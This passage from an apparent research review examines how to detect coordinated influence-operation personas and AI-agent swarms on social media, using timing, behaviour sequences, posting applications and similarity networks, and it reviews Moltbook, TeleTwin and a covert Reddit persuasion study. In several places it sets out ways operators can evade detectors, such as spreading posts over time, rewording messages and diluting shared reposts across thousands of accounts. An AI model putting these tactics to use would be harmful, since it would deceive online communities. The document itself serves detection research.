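
Detectors can also be unfair to people who don't use a model. Dawkins and colleagues cite evidence that false positive rates may be higher for some demographic groups and for people with different language skills. Trokhymovych and colleagues say that nobody should use their detectors to ban accounts automatically, and that a person should review each case before a platform acts.

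## Do timing and account behaviour still give a persona away?

A language model can improve a persona's posts without changing when the account was opened, when it posts or which application it uses. Investigators can check these signals without reading the posts, so the signals should stay useful against a model that only writes. An AI agent that also decides when to act is harder to detect this way.

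### Schedules, creation dates and changes of use

The office-hours pattern that Schoch and colleagues found is the simplest of these cues. Another is a peak in creation dates, which appears when an operator opens many accounts at once. *How does Twitter account moderation work?* studied more than 16 million users who tweeted around major events, including the war in Ukraine and the 2022 French presidential election. It found several such peaks, some at the election rounds, and Twitter later suspended many of the new accounts. But elections also attract genuine newcomers. Twitter also acted more readily against recently created accounts, so the suspensions are not independent evidence that new accounts are fake. *Investigating coordinated account creation using burst detection and network analysis* combines two kinds of evidence, which could help separate accounts that were only created at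 the same time from those that also act together.

An operator with older accounts avoids the peak, but the accounts' histories may not suit their new purpose. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) describes an account that becomes very active after a long silence and one that switches from personal posts to links. It also shows how @TEN_GOP, a Russian troll account, shifted suddenly between varied, human-looking activity and repetitive runs. Genuine accounts change too, and someone who joined as a student to follow a band may return five years later to post about childcare.

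The number of languages an account posts in can be just as revealing. In one group of 79 accounts from an Emirati operation, accounts posted in an average of almost nine languages each, according to *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*.

### From actions to a sequence

For most of these cues, someone has to decide in advance what looks suspicious. In *A language framework for modeling social media account behavior*, Nwala, Flammini and Menczer (2023) instead turn everything an account does into a string of symbols and use a program to compare the strings.

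Suppose that an invented persona, Ana, posts a message on Monday and reposts two strangers within the next minute. Three hours later Ana replies to a friend. On Tuesday Ana again posts a message and quickly reposts two strangers. With T for a post, r for a repost of a stranger, P for a reply to a friend and a dot for a pause of at least a minute, the account's string is:

`Trr.P.Trr`

The program cuts this into overlapping pairs (Tr, rr, r., .P and so on) and counts them. Here are the counts for Ana and two more invented accounts, Ben (`Tr.P.Trr`) and Carla (`T.P.r.P`):

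| Pair | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tr | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| rr | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| r. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| .P | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| P. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| .T | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| T. | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| .r | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Cosine similarity then compares two columns of counts, a and b:

similarity = Σ(a × b) / (√Σa² × √Σb²)

The score is 1 when two accounts use the pairs in the same proportions and 0 when they share none. Ana and Ben score 0.96, while Ana and Carla score 0.41. The calculation does not use what the accounts wrote.

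The real method uses different symbols for pauses of minutes, hours, days and longer, and adds a second string for the type of content, such as text, links, hashtags and images. It also gives rarer pairs more weight by multiplying each count by 1 + log(D/d), where D is the number of accounts and d is the number that use the pair. With 1,000 accounts and natural logarithms, a pair that every account uses keeps its original count, while the count for a pair that only ten accounts use is multiplied by 5.6.

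Nwala and colleagues tested this on 36 operations, with control accounts that had used the same hashtags on the same dates. Their program gave each account the label held by the majority of the accounts that behaved most like it. With data from only the first ten weeks of each operation's activity, the average F1 was 0.66. This was better than separate searches for synchronised posting, shared reposts and repeated hashtag sequences, but results varied widely, with an F1 of 0.996 for one Chinese operation and 0.20 for the Emirati one.

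The scores were much higher for the last weeks before Twitter removed the accounts. The sequence method then averaged 0.82, and the search for synchronised posting averaged 0.86. In the operation run from Egypt and the UAE, that search identified none of the accounts early on and all of them at the end. Nwala and colleagues suggest that Twitter caught the operations when their behaviour had become more conspicuous. A test on an operation's final weeks may therefore greatly overstate how well a detector would have worked earlier, when stopping the operation would have mattered more.

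Even the early results depend on the program having been given the correct label of every account except the one it was classifying. An investigator facing a new operation would have no labelled accounts from it to compare with.

Similar behaviour also doesn't prove deceit. When the researchers grouped very active accounts that tweeted about COVID-19 vaccines, they found three that had each retweeted the same account exactly 1,004 times. But they also found openly automated accounts that announced vaccine appointments, and one group contained both a misinformation website's account and a legitimate local news station's, because the two did post in similar ways.

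### Reactions to other people

The order of an account's own actions may reveal less than how it responds to others. In *Exposing influence campaigns in the age of LLMs*, Ezzeddine, Ayoub and colleagues (2023) combined each account's actions with the reposts, replies and mentions it received. They compared 342 Russian trolls with 1,981 other users from discussions of the 2016 US election. A neural network classified stretches of each account's history, and the account's score was the share labelled troll-like.

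This separated the two groups with an AUC of about 0.91. Without the feedback, the network missed nearly all of the troll sequences. Most trolls kept posting or reposting regardless of the response they got. Only about 6% of them belonged to a group of accounts that often replied to or mentioned others, compared with 20% of ordinary users. In a second test on operations from several countries during the 2020 US election, the AUC was about 0.80.

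Ezzeddine and colleagues argue that behaviour is harder to imitate than language. That is plausible, but the trolls they studied were people, not language models. Two older methods that used the trolls' language reached an AUC of almost 1 on the same 2016 accounts, so behaviour was the weaker cue before language models arrived. It may become the stronger one if fluent text removes the language cues. But behavioural cues could weaken too, because an agent that reads every reply before acting could respond to people more than a troll with a quota did.

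The method is also hard to apply to the archives, because they record what an operation's accounts did but not the replies and reposts those accounts received from other people.

### How much an account changes

Ariyarathne and colleagues used the same strings but measured how much each account's behaviour changed. They cut an account's string into segments, for instance at every pause longer than an hour, and compared each segment with the previous one or with all earlier ones.

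One of their measures uses file compression. A compression program saves space by exploiting repetition, so two segments that follow the same pattern take little more space together than one does alone. If C is the size after compression:

distance = (C(both together) − C(smaller)) / C(larger)

Suppose two sessions compress to 20 and 25 bytes separately. If they compress to 28 bytes together, the distance between them is (28 − 20)/25, or 0.32. If they have nothing in common and need 45 bytes together, the distance is 1. The researchers sorted each account's distances into ten ranges for its actions and ten for its content, which gave 20 numbers per account. They then classified each account by its nearest neighbours, much as in the earlier study.

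In the human accounts, distances measured with cosine similarity mostly fell between 0.1 and 0.3. People had habits but didn't repeat themselves exactly. Some bots hardly changed, while others changed drastically, possibly because someone had repurposed them. On about 75,000 labelled accounts, the 20 numbers gave an F1 of 0.86 for spotting bots, compared with 0.92 for Botometer, an established detector that uses more than 1,000 features.

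For state operations, the researchers used 32 campaigns and equal numbers of operation and control accounts:

| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Change in behaviour | 0.88 |
| Synchronised posting | 0.76 |
| Shared hashtags | 0.56 |
| Shared reposts | 0.53 |

Detection based on behaviour change scored between 0.71 for Qatar and 1.00 for one Chinese and one Venezuelan campaign. Its lead over the other methods is less impressive than it looks, because several of those methods' scores for individual campaigns are exactly 0.67, which a detector can get by flagging every account when half of them are fake.

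The 0.88 is probably too high as well. The researchers reported the best result from several versions of their method, and the classifier was again given the labels of all the other accounts. Missing days in the controls' histories also create false pauses, and because the method cuts histories at pauses, it may partly have detected how the data was collected. Even if the 0.88 is accurate, a detector that misjudges 12% of both fake and real accounts would be right in only about 7% of its flags if one account in 100 were fake.

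The fox8 bots show why judging accounts one at a time can fail. Their mix of posting, replying and reposting changed over time about as much as a human account's did, with most distances between 0.1 and 0.3. The type of content they posted varied more, but many individual bots would still have looked normal. They could be detected because they resembled one another, and the classifier reached an F1 of 0.94 when it had labelled neighbours for comparison.

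Detection based on synchronised posting scored 0.99 on the same botnet, fox8, but this may be weak evidence about the bots. The human accounts' tweets were years older, so a bot could easily post in the same half hour as another bot but not as any of the humans.

### The application behind a post

Twitter used to show which application had sent each tweet, such as its own iPhone app or a scheduling tool. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* examined this record for 43 operations that Twitter removed between 2018 and 2021. The accounts used 3,877 applications. The researchers focused on 496 that were neither private experiments nor tools everyone used. These 496 applications sent 21 million tweets.

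The largest group of related names contained 48 applications, each called "erased" followed by a number. Some served operations linked to many countries, including Iran, Cuba, China and Serbia. The researchers think a supplier probably rented them out, but could not confirm this because the applications were gone. The shared name is weak evidence of a common supplier, since a platform might give such a label to any deleted application. The fact that several operations used the same numbered application is stronger evidence, although a genuine commercial service could also have unrelated customers.

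Other operators disguised their tools with names that closely resembled those of Twitter's own apps. When the researchers connected a test account to one of a family of web games, the game used the account, without notifying them, to follow three cryptocurrency accounts and like four posts. A genuine user's account can therefore take part in manipulation without the user's knowledge.

The applications that accounts used to post also exposed central control. A dozen Internet Research Agency accounts shared four applications, which retweeted real news outlets alongside fake local ones such as @TodayPittsburgh. Activity on the four applications rose and fell in the same hours, with a correlation of about 0.75. In Ecuador, 260 accounts used one social media management tool to post political comments, football and shopping offers. The mixture may have made each account look more natural, but daily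 activity correlated above 0.8 in about one in six pairs of accounts.

The researchers selected these striking examples from the largest groups they found. They also ran a more demanding test on the 26 labelled campaigns, using a method that had no examples of known fakes. The method first linked accounts by hashtags, web links, reposts and synchronised activity. For each pair of accounts, it then counted how many of these indicators connected them more strongly than chance would explain. An account's score was its highest count with any other account.

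The median AUC was 0.56, barely above guessing. Adding the posting application raised it to 0.64, with an improvement in every campaign except Cuba's. That is still much weaker than the results from methods that used the other accounts' labels, but it may be closer to what an investigator could expect with a new operation.

Outsiders can no longer see which application was used to post on X, because X has removed that information from the data it provides. X itself should still be able to look for accounts that share an application, since software that posts through its API has to identify itself to the platform, but nobody outside the company could check what it found. Software that operates an ordinary browser or phone app might not leave a distinctive application name.

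### TRACE-Bot's 98%

If no single cue is strong enough, a detector can combine several. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) detects bots that use language models by combining profile information, scores from two detectors of generated text, and the order of an account's posts, reposts and replies. It classified 98.46% of accounts correctly on fox8 and 97.50% on BotSim-24, a collection of simulated bots and genuine users.

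The fox8 test set held about 456 accounts, so the detector made only around seven mistakes. But profile information alone did just as well there, and on BotSim-24 it did better than the full detector:

| Information used | fox8 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Generated-text scores only | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| Order of actions only | 88.2% | 55.0% |

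The profile data included creation dates, follower counts and account settings. These can be excellent cues, but fox8's human accounts came from older collections, so the detector may have learned to tell older accounts from newer ones. On BotSim-24, it may have learned how the simulation filled in its profiles. Neither dataset can show whether the detector would recognise a carefully prepared persona among accounts of the same age and from the same community.

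The results provide even less evidence about schedules, because the sequence recorded the order of an account's actions but not the time between them. On BotSim-24, the sequence did hardly better than chance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only English-language Twitter data and did not thoroughly test older kinds of bot. Their 98% result is good evidence that the detector can separate the groups in these two collections, but weak evidence about how it would perform on a live platform.

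### When an agent sets the schedule

*Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026) separates how an agent acts from when it acts. In its simulation of an email network, each activated agent can reply, start a conversation or do nothing. The same distinction applies to personas. If a model only writes posts, staff or separate software must set the schedule, whereas an agent can wait for a relevant event, answer someone or stay silent.

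The data on how agents time their posts come mostly from Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026 for AI agents. Many of them ran on software that woke them at regular intervals to check the site. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used this to look for people intervening, with a measure called the coefficient of variation:

variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

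An account that posts every four hours scores 0 because the gaps between its posts don't vary. One with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours between posts has the same average gap but scores 1.3. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, and Li considered these autonomous. Another 54.8% scored above 1, which Li took as a sign of human influence.

The first finding is useful because it shows that some agents keep a mechanical rhythm. The second is less certain because an agent can post irregularly without any human involvement. For example, an agent that wakes every half hour and has a one-in-ten chance of posting each time will score about 0.95. Changes to its instructions could raise the score further.

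Li found support in a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent's owner had to log it in again. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits the idea that their owners were watching closely. But a long gap also raises the irregularity score. An agent with 20 four-hour gaps and one 44-hour gap would score about 1.4, unless the calculation excluded the shutdown.

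In other Moltbook data, agents posted faster than any person could. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes one account that wrote 6,224 comments in eleven days. Almost half came within five seconds of the previous one, and some of more than 500 characters came milliseconds apart. Li also found four accounts that together produced 32% of all comments on the site, with timing coordinated to less than a second.

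Shared instructions may be a more lasting cue. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) followed more than 120,000 agents on Moltbook for 40 days and traced three abrupt shifts in activity to changes in the site's instructions. After one change, daily posts halved. An operator who manages hundreds of personas through common instructions might cause similar shifts, and investigators could look for accounts that change their habits on the same day. That is an inference from Moltbook, though, where nobody had much reason to make an agent pass for a human.

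Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to post irregularly, and nothing in the Moltbook data suggests that this would be difficult. But none of these studies tested whether agents could keep up a believable routine for months while posing as members of a human community, so it is still conjecture that they could. The opposite claim, that behaviour will remain harder to fake than language, is also untested in this way.

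Some cues will be easier for an agent to alter than others:

| Cue | If a model only writes the posts | If an agent also decides when to act |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of activity | Set by staff or scheduling software, as before | Can change immediately |
| Bursts | Little reason to change | Can become rarer, or much faster than a person could manage |
| Creation date | Fixed | Fixed |
| Earlier silences and changes of topic | Remain unless someone deletes the posts | Remain, though later changes can be gradual |
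| Posting application | Unchanged | Can change, but the agent still needs a way onto the platform |

The creation date is the hardest of these signals to escape. If an operator opened 200 accounts in one afternoon, they will still share a creation date when agents start running them a year later. Older accounts taken over from other people would avoid this problem, but the operator would have to make each new persona fit the account's history.

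## Do network ties still reveal coordination?

An AI agent that writes fluently and posts at believable hours could look normal to anyone who examines only its account. Its similarities to other accounts may still expose it, because personas in the same operation tend to promote the same posts, links and people. A similarity network makes that overlap visible.

### From reposts to clusters

Pacheco and colleagues built one such network from a collection of 11,669 Twitter accounts that had discussed the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation that disinformation campaigns targeted during the Syrian civil war. They listed the tweets each account had reposted and left out accounts with fewer than ten reposts, which offered too little evidence. They then compared every pair of lists using cosine similarity, the measure that Nwala and colleagues applied to sequences of actions. Suppose that two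 accounts each reposted ten tweets and have eight of them in common. If every tweet counts equally:

similarity = 8 / (√10 × √10) = 0.8

Counting every tweet equally has an obvious flaw, because half the population may have reposted the same joke. Pacheco and colleagues therefore gave rarer tweets more weight, much as Nwala and colleagues did with rarer pairs of actions. With a weight of log(accounts / reposters), using natural logarithms, a tweet that ten of 1,000 accounts reposted gets 4.6, and one that 500 reposted gets 0.7. The same overlap of eight in ten can then produce very different scores:

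| The eight shared tweets | The two other tweets on each list | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| As popular as the others | As popular as the shared ones | 0.80 |
| 500 reposters each | 10 reposters each | 0.08 |
| 10 reposters each | 500 reposters each | 0.99 |

Next, the researchers kept only the 0.5% of links with the highest similarity. They treated accounts that were still connected, directly or through others, as a cluster. Two groups stood out, one that reposted messages supporting the White Helmets and one that reposted attacks on them.

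A rule that keeps the top 0.5% always keeps something, even in a population with no influence operation. Pacheco and colleagues recommend inspecting each cluster by hand and say that the method cannot establish intent or authenticity.

If a language model rewords every original post, a search for similar text will find fewer matches, but the 0.8 in the example will not change, because a plain repost contains none of the account's own wording. An operator could remove the tie by having each persona write its own version of a message instead of reposting it, but the message would then lose the extra reposts that help a particular post spread.

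Hashtags may also stay the same when a campaign rewords its posts. Pacheco and colleagues reasoned that it has to use the hashtags its audience follows, however it phrases the rest. In tweets from around the 2018 US midterm elections, they linked accounts that used the same long sequence of hashtags on the same day, and found 1,809 accounts linked this way.

### Ties in known operations

Schoch and colleagues checked whether ties like these appear beyond a few famous cases. They studied 46 campaigns, all from Twitter's archive except one by the South Korean secret service, and linked two accounts if they had posted or reposted the same message close together in time. On average, 74% of a campaign's accounts had at least one such link. Even the Internet Research Agency's accounts posing as Black Lives Matter activists and those posing as Trump supporters belonged to one connected network.

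Their explanation is that hired workers have little reason to make an effort and organisers cannot watch everyone, so workers save time by reusing messages or posting from several accounts at once. This is convincing for a troll farm but may not apply to AI agents, which can write new sentences with almost no effort. Automation could remove most of the ties if they came only from laziness, but many would remain if they also came from having the same things to promote. The 74% combines copied posts with shared reposts, so it does not show how much of the pattern would remain if the posts were reworded.

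The false positive rate of about 1% in their US comparison also depends on the number of ordinary users in the sample. In a sample ten times larger, each ordinary user would have ten times as many others to match by chance. If these matches were independent, the share of ordinary users with at least one would rise from about 1% to nearly 10%. An investigator searching a whole platform would need a stricter rule, such as requiring repeated matches.

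In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023) used a harder test that put operation accounts and control accounts in the same network. They examined operations from China, Cuba, Iran, Russia and Venezuela, plus a combined set from Egypt and the UAE, and built a separate network for each of five kinds of tie. They kept only the strongest links, first using thresholds from earlier studies and then thresholds chosen to give the best results.

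| What two accounts had in common | AUC, earlier thresholds | AUC, best thresholds | Share of operation accounts in the network, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reposts of the same tweets | 0.55 | 0.69 | 58% (China) to 94% (Cuba) |
| The same links | 0.61 | 0.72 | 44% (Cuba) to 94% (Russia) |
| The same sequence of hashtags | 0.59 | 0.68 | 17% (China) to 82% (Cuba) |
| Very quick reposts of the same accounts | 0.53 | 0.62 | 11% (Egypt and UAE) to 71% (Cuba) |
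| Similar text | 0.47 | 0.52 | 32% (China) to 90% (Russia) |

These scores are much less impressive than the 74%. Finding an operation account in a network is useful only if ordinary accounts are mostly absent from that network or look different in it. Text similarity, for instance, placed 90% of the Russian accounts in a network, but across the six sets it hardly separated operations from controls. This is mildly good news for investigators worried about generated text, because rewording weakens text similarity the most, and it was already the least useful of the five ties.

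Luceri and colleagues got much better results by scoring accounts by eigenvector centrality, which is high when an account has ties to many accounts that are themselves well connected. They chose this measure because two fans of the same singer may be extremely similar to each other, while a campaign account is often moderately similar to dozens of others. They also merged the five networks, linking two accounts if they were linked in any of the five. The average AUC rose to 0.83, and calculating centrality requires no labelled examples. A classifier trained on labelled accounts from the same operations reached 0.94.

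Part of the improvement may come from the data. The 33 Venezuelan operation accounts averaged about 288,000 tweets each, compared with about 180 for their controls. An account with that many tweets has far more chances to have something in common with another account, and the merged network counts any link. Luceri and colleagues acknowledge a related problem: differences in the controls' activity or keywords could place them in separate networks whether or not they are genuine.

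Combining several ties still makes sense, because no single one worked everywhere and operations change their habits. In *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning*, Chinese and Iranian campaigns that Twitter exposed in 2019 showed little near-simultaneous sharing of links, but later campaigns from the same countries showed much more. Researchers disagree somewhat about how to combine the ties. *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* found that merging all the networks into one can hide groups that remain visible when the analysis keeps each kind of action separate. The choice matters more for mapping an operation's subgroups than for scoring its accounts.

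### Unfamiliar campaigns

Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) reported much lower scores in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*. They judged a whole community's activity over a day or a week, rather than single accounts. They built networks for six kinds of shared action and summarised each with seven numbers, such as its number of accounts and the size of its clusters. They then tested whether a classifier could separate ten state-backed campaigns from four legitimate communities: members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament, academics and a random set of users.

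The classifier's F1 was as high as 0.98 when it had been trained on earlier activity from the same campaigns and communities. On campaigns and communities that were not in its training data, its best F1 was 0.71, in a test with three legitimate communities for each campaign. With nine for each campaign, F1 fell to 0.52 for daily activity and 0.40 for weekly activity, and only 28% of the alarms in that weekly test were correct.

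Several of the classifier's worst false alarms had innocent explanations. It flagged members of Congress as an influence operation when they reacted to the 2019 State of the Union address, and did the same with British members of Parliament on Remembrance Sunday. But on seven of the ten days it most often got wrong, the errors had no obvious cause and there was rather little coordinated activity, so excluding big political events would not have fixed the problem.

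Schoch and colleagues object that these are poor comparison groups. Staff often run politicians' accounts, and neither politicians nor academics resemble the ordinary citizens whom an astroturfing campaign imitates. This is a fair objection to using the results to estimate how often ordinary users would be flagged. The results still count against the method, because real platforms contain politicians, campaign staff and professional activists, and a detector has to handle them too. The drop from 0.98 to 0.71 or less also shows how much worse the method works when a campaign is new.

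Pantè and colleagues also used comparison groups to test the disputed claim that states coordinate their operations with each other. *Evidence of inter-state coordination amongst state-backed information operations* had based that claim on interactions between accounts, but the evidence disappeared once the team added controls. Their similarity networks at first seemed to show Russia, China and Iran coordinating, and that pattern also disappeared with controls. Only Armenia and Russia were more alike than their controls, in shared reposts, and that difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.39).

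### Agents with a common goal

The archived operations had human operators, so they cannot show whether AI agents would leave the same ties. Orlando and colleagues looked for these ties in a simulated social network of 50 agents. Ten were operators told to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign's message and half opposed. The researchers ran three versions of the campaign, three times each. In the first, the operators knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they periodically discussed results and agreed on a strategy.

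| | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint strategy | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of reposts | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Similarity of original posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Share of operators' reposts that went to other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |

In the first column, nobody had told the operators who else was working for the campaign, and only nine of the other 49 agents were, yet 82% of the operators' reposts went to fellow operators. This supports the idea that a common goal creates ties without laziness or central instructions. The ordinary agents ran on the same language model, so a shared writing style cannot explain why operators reposted each other so often.

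Orlando and colleagues measured similarity but did not run a detector, so the simulation does not show how many operators a detector would have caught or how many ordinary agents it would have wrongly flagged. The 0.11 baseline is also low because it covers ordinary agents in general, half of whom opposed the campaign. Supporters of one candidate would probably have had more in common. Some overlap was also hard to avoid with ten operators in a tiny network.

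### Planted campaigns on Telegram

*TeleTwin* did test detectors, and its researchers knew exactly which channels belonged to each campaign because they had created them. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the Israel–Gaza and Iran–Israel conflicts in 2025. They then added generated campaigns of five to 20 channels to this dataset, never to Telegram itself. Each campaign channel published ten ordinary-looking posts a day as cover, along with one or four posts that pushed an invented story.

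Three of the five detectors worked only against the behaviour they were built to find. Rewording defeated the search for identical text. The detector for synchronised posting reached an AUC of at least 0.95 when a campaign's channels posted within five minutes of one another, but dropped to between 0.42 and 0.54 when they spread the posts over six hours. The detector for shared links was perfect when the posts contained a common link and useless otherwise.

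A detector that compared meaning did far better. It converted posts into embeddings and looked for pairs from different channels that were unusually close in meaning and published within six hours of each other. For every campaign with four posts a day, its AUC was 1.00, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. Rewording or translating a claim therefore doesn't remove the connection between accounts that keep making it.

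The detector performed poorly when the channels made the claim only once a day and the story contained no distinctive names. An investigator who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one from the campaign, even though the AUC was 0.94 for reworded posts and 0.87 when each channel told the story in its own borrowed voice. To catch eight of the ten channels in the campaign with borrowed voices, the detector had to flag about 17% of the genuine channels, or roughly 30.

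None of the five detectors compared which posts the channels had forwarded, Telegram's equivalent of reposting, although rewording should affect that tie least. The experiment's campaigns spread their stories through original posts, so they are a poor test of whether investigators can find joint amplification, though a good one for finding repeated messages.

### When the background is simulated too

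*TeleTwin* also replaced most of the real channels with agents. The simulation's daily volume of posts about the conflict rose and fell with the real volume, with a correlation of 0.86, and the agents reacted to the outbreak of the Iran–Israel war in June without being told to. But on the first day of the war, posts about the conflict only roughly doubled in the simulation, while in reality they increased more than tenfold.

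Every detector failed inside this simulation. The one that compared meaning had found the equivalent campaign perfectly among real channels, but here its AUC was about 0.6. To catch 80% of the campaign channels, it had to flag at least 62 of the 120 others. The main reason was that ordinary channels in the simulation were, by the detector's measure, about 40 times as similar to one another as in the real data, so the whole population looked like a campaign. The campaign channels also published more cover posts than in the other test, which weakened the signal further.

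These failures are better evidence about the simulation than about Telegram. The results from campaigns planted among real messages are much more trustworthy, although those campaigns were still artificial, their channels had only two weeks of history, and one model wrote all the text. The 40-fold difference is also a reason to distrust exact numbers from other agent simulations, including the similarity scores of Orlando and colleagues. These simulations are a better guide to the direction of an effect, such as agents with a common goal becoming more alike than agents without one.

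If many genuine users let similar models write their posts, a campaign could become harder to find by its message, because genuine users' posts would resemble one another too. Other kinds of tie can also become less useful for detection. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (Bu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that graph-based detectors do much worse when bots imitate the structure of human social networks.

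### Fans, activists and parties

Many honest people coordinate. Fans agree to push a song's hashtag, activists share a list of posts to promote, and parties send the day's message to their members. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter*, Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues (2022) treat coordination, inauthenticity and harm as three separate properties. One person with a single fake account, for example, is inauthentic but coordinates with nobody. They note that researchers have become fairly good at finding coordination but have had only limited success in telling authentic coordination from inauthentic coordination.

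Network ties can reveal coordination without showing whether it is malicious. In a study by Pacheco and colleagues, the largest group of accounts with matching hashtags on one day had 404 members, who all appeared to be campaigning for stricter gun control. They were using an app called Backfire Trump, which tweeted at the president on their behalf whenever someone died from gun violence. The app coordinated the tweets centrally and automatically, but the users had apparently signed up for it. Some researchers have assumed that extreme similarity must be malicious, which would have led them to count this group as an influence operation.

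Schoch and colleagues reply that grassroots movements produce a different pattern. Their members respond to friends and adapt what they see, so similar messages spread gradually, while workers following an instruction post the same thing at almost the same time. They tested this on a German campaign that used the hashtag #allesindenArm to encourage COVID-19 vaccination. Its participants shared identical posts and reposts about as rarely as random users did.

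This is good evidence that a genuine movement need not look like astroturfing, but it comes from only one movement, whose members wrote personal messages. Backfire Trump users did not, and neither do supporters who paste a text from their party. Timing can distinguish loosely organised movements from tightly organised campaigns, but not an open campaign from a secret one when both are tightly organised.

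A better reply is to compare suspicious accounts with controls from the same conversation, which shows how much similarity a shared interest produces by itself. This works well for distinguishing an operation from fans who like the same things, but less well for distinguishing it from activists who follow a plan, because their accounts will also be more similar than those of other people with the same interests.

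Such mistakes may also fall mainly on certain communities. When *TeleTwin*'s detector for meaning searched for the quiet campaign with borrowed voices, it wrongly flagged 27% to 30% of the channels in each of three groups: those that collect reports from open sources, those aligned with Iran and those offering alternative views of geopolitics. It flagged 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. Some groups were very small, so the percentages are rough. The likely reason for the mistakes is that channels relaying the same news agencies or official sources post similar content.

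The problem gets worse when a campaign influences ordinary channels. In the *TeleTwin* simulation, some ordinary channels picked up a campaign's invented story and repeated it in their own words. In each of two runs, the detector wrongly flagged 60-odd ordinary channels, including 11 that had repeated the story and whose messages had become hard to distinguish from the campaign's.

A similarity network is therefore best at showing that accounts are not acting independently. To show that they are deceiving people, investigators need evidence about who runs them and whether the participants have hidden their connection. A platform might find such evidence in login records, and a journalist might find it on a public page inviting volunteers. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) describes similar accounts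 from the 2019 UK general election as coordinated but not as inauthentic, because the data were not enough to establish whether the accounts were authentic.

### Amplifying without common targets

An operator who knows how these networks work could give every persona different things to repost. Suppose that the operator has a list of tweets to promote, and that each account reposts ten of them at random. If every tweet counts equally, the reposts each tweet receives are simply the number of accounts multiplied by their average similarity:

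| Accounts | Tweets on the list | Reposts for each tweet | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.01 |

An operator with 100 accounts can't hide the overlap between them without losing the boost, but one with 10,000 can get a large boost from accounts that look almost unrelated when compared in pairs. Each account would still share at least one tweet with more than 900 others, and centrality can pick up this kind of weak but widespread similarity. Genuine fans of the same posts would share some tweets too, so detection would depend on whether the operation's accounts had more such ties than the fans did. Obtaining and running 10,000 accounts would also create other evidence.

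In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, ordinary agents reposted an operator's post an average of 0.75 times when the operators knew only their goal, 1.02 times when they knew their teammates and 1.19 times when they agreed on a strategy. The operators' own reposts also became more similar across these three versions. This rise in both influence and similarity fits the idea of a trade-off, but the researchers did not vary shared targets independently of other factors, so something else about the better-organised teams may have led to the extra reposts.

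More coordination does not always bring more reach. In the UK election data, Cinelli and colleagues found that coordinated accounts reposted faster than others and drew in slightly more users. But as more coordinated accounts joined a chain of reposts, links between them and other accounts levelled off at about half of all links in the chain. Di Marco and colleagues found that coordinated accounts had little influence in the same election, although they estimated that several state-backed operations had accounts in positions at least as influential as those of the best-connected users.

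Neither study can show what a well-hidden operation would achieve. In the UK data, the researchers identified coordinated accounts by their similar reposts, so they would have counted accounts in an operation that avoided common targets as ordinary users. The state-backed operations came from the archives, so they had already been caught. The estimates of their influence also came from a model of how information might spread through the network, not from measuring how many people changed their behaviour.

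An operation can hide more easily when it wants to spread an idea than when it wants to promote a particular post. In the *TeleTwin* simulation, ordinary channels hardly ever forwarded a campaign's posts, but in a week they published between 24 and 50 posts of their own that repeated its story. The campaign's channels pushed that story four times a day, though, and at that rate the meaning-based detector found every campaign planted among real channels. Simulated channels may repeat a story more readily than real ones would, because they have no memory beyond the last few hours and all run on the same model.

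One mention a day escaped the detector, but the experiments did not measure whether it would persuade anyone. An operator can avoid shared links, hashtags and reposts and still have many personas argue for the same conclusion. But the personas then have to repeat that conclusion often enough for people to notice, and a detector based on meaning is designed to find that repetition.

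## What recent operations and one field experiment show

Unlike the Telegram experiments, a study by University of Zurich researchers tested generated personas on real people. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers ran AI-written accounts in a Reddit forum without its members' knowledge, and they tuned one of their models on the forum's comments. The operations exposed since 2024 are messier evidence because they were not controlled studies. In each case it helps to ask what the model did, what gave the accounts away, who held that evidence and how many people the accounts reached.

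### A tuned model in a live forum

The forum, r/ChangeMyView, has almost four million users. Members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. When a reply changes their mind, even partly, they award it a "delta", which leaves a public record of who persuaded whom.

The researchers described their design in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*. They randomly assigned each new post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the poster's history. In the "community aligned" condition, the replies came from a version of GPT-4o tuned on past comments that had won deltas. In all three, a language model picked the best of 16 candidate replies. The researchers say they checked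 every comment for harmful content.

| Condition | Comments that won a delta | 95% confidence interval | Regular users it outdid | Experts it outdid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13–25% | 99% | 98% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% | 99% | 96% |
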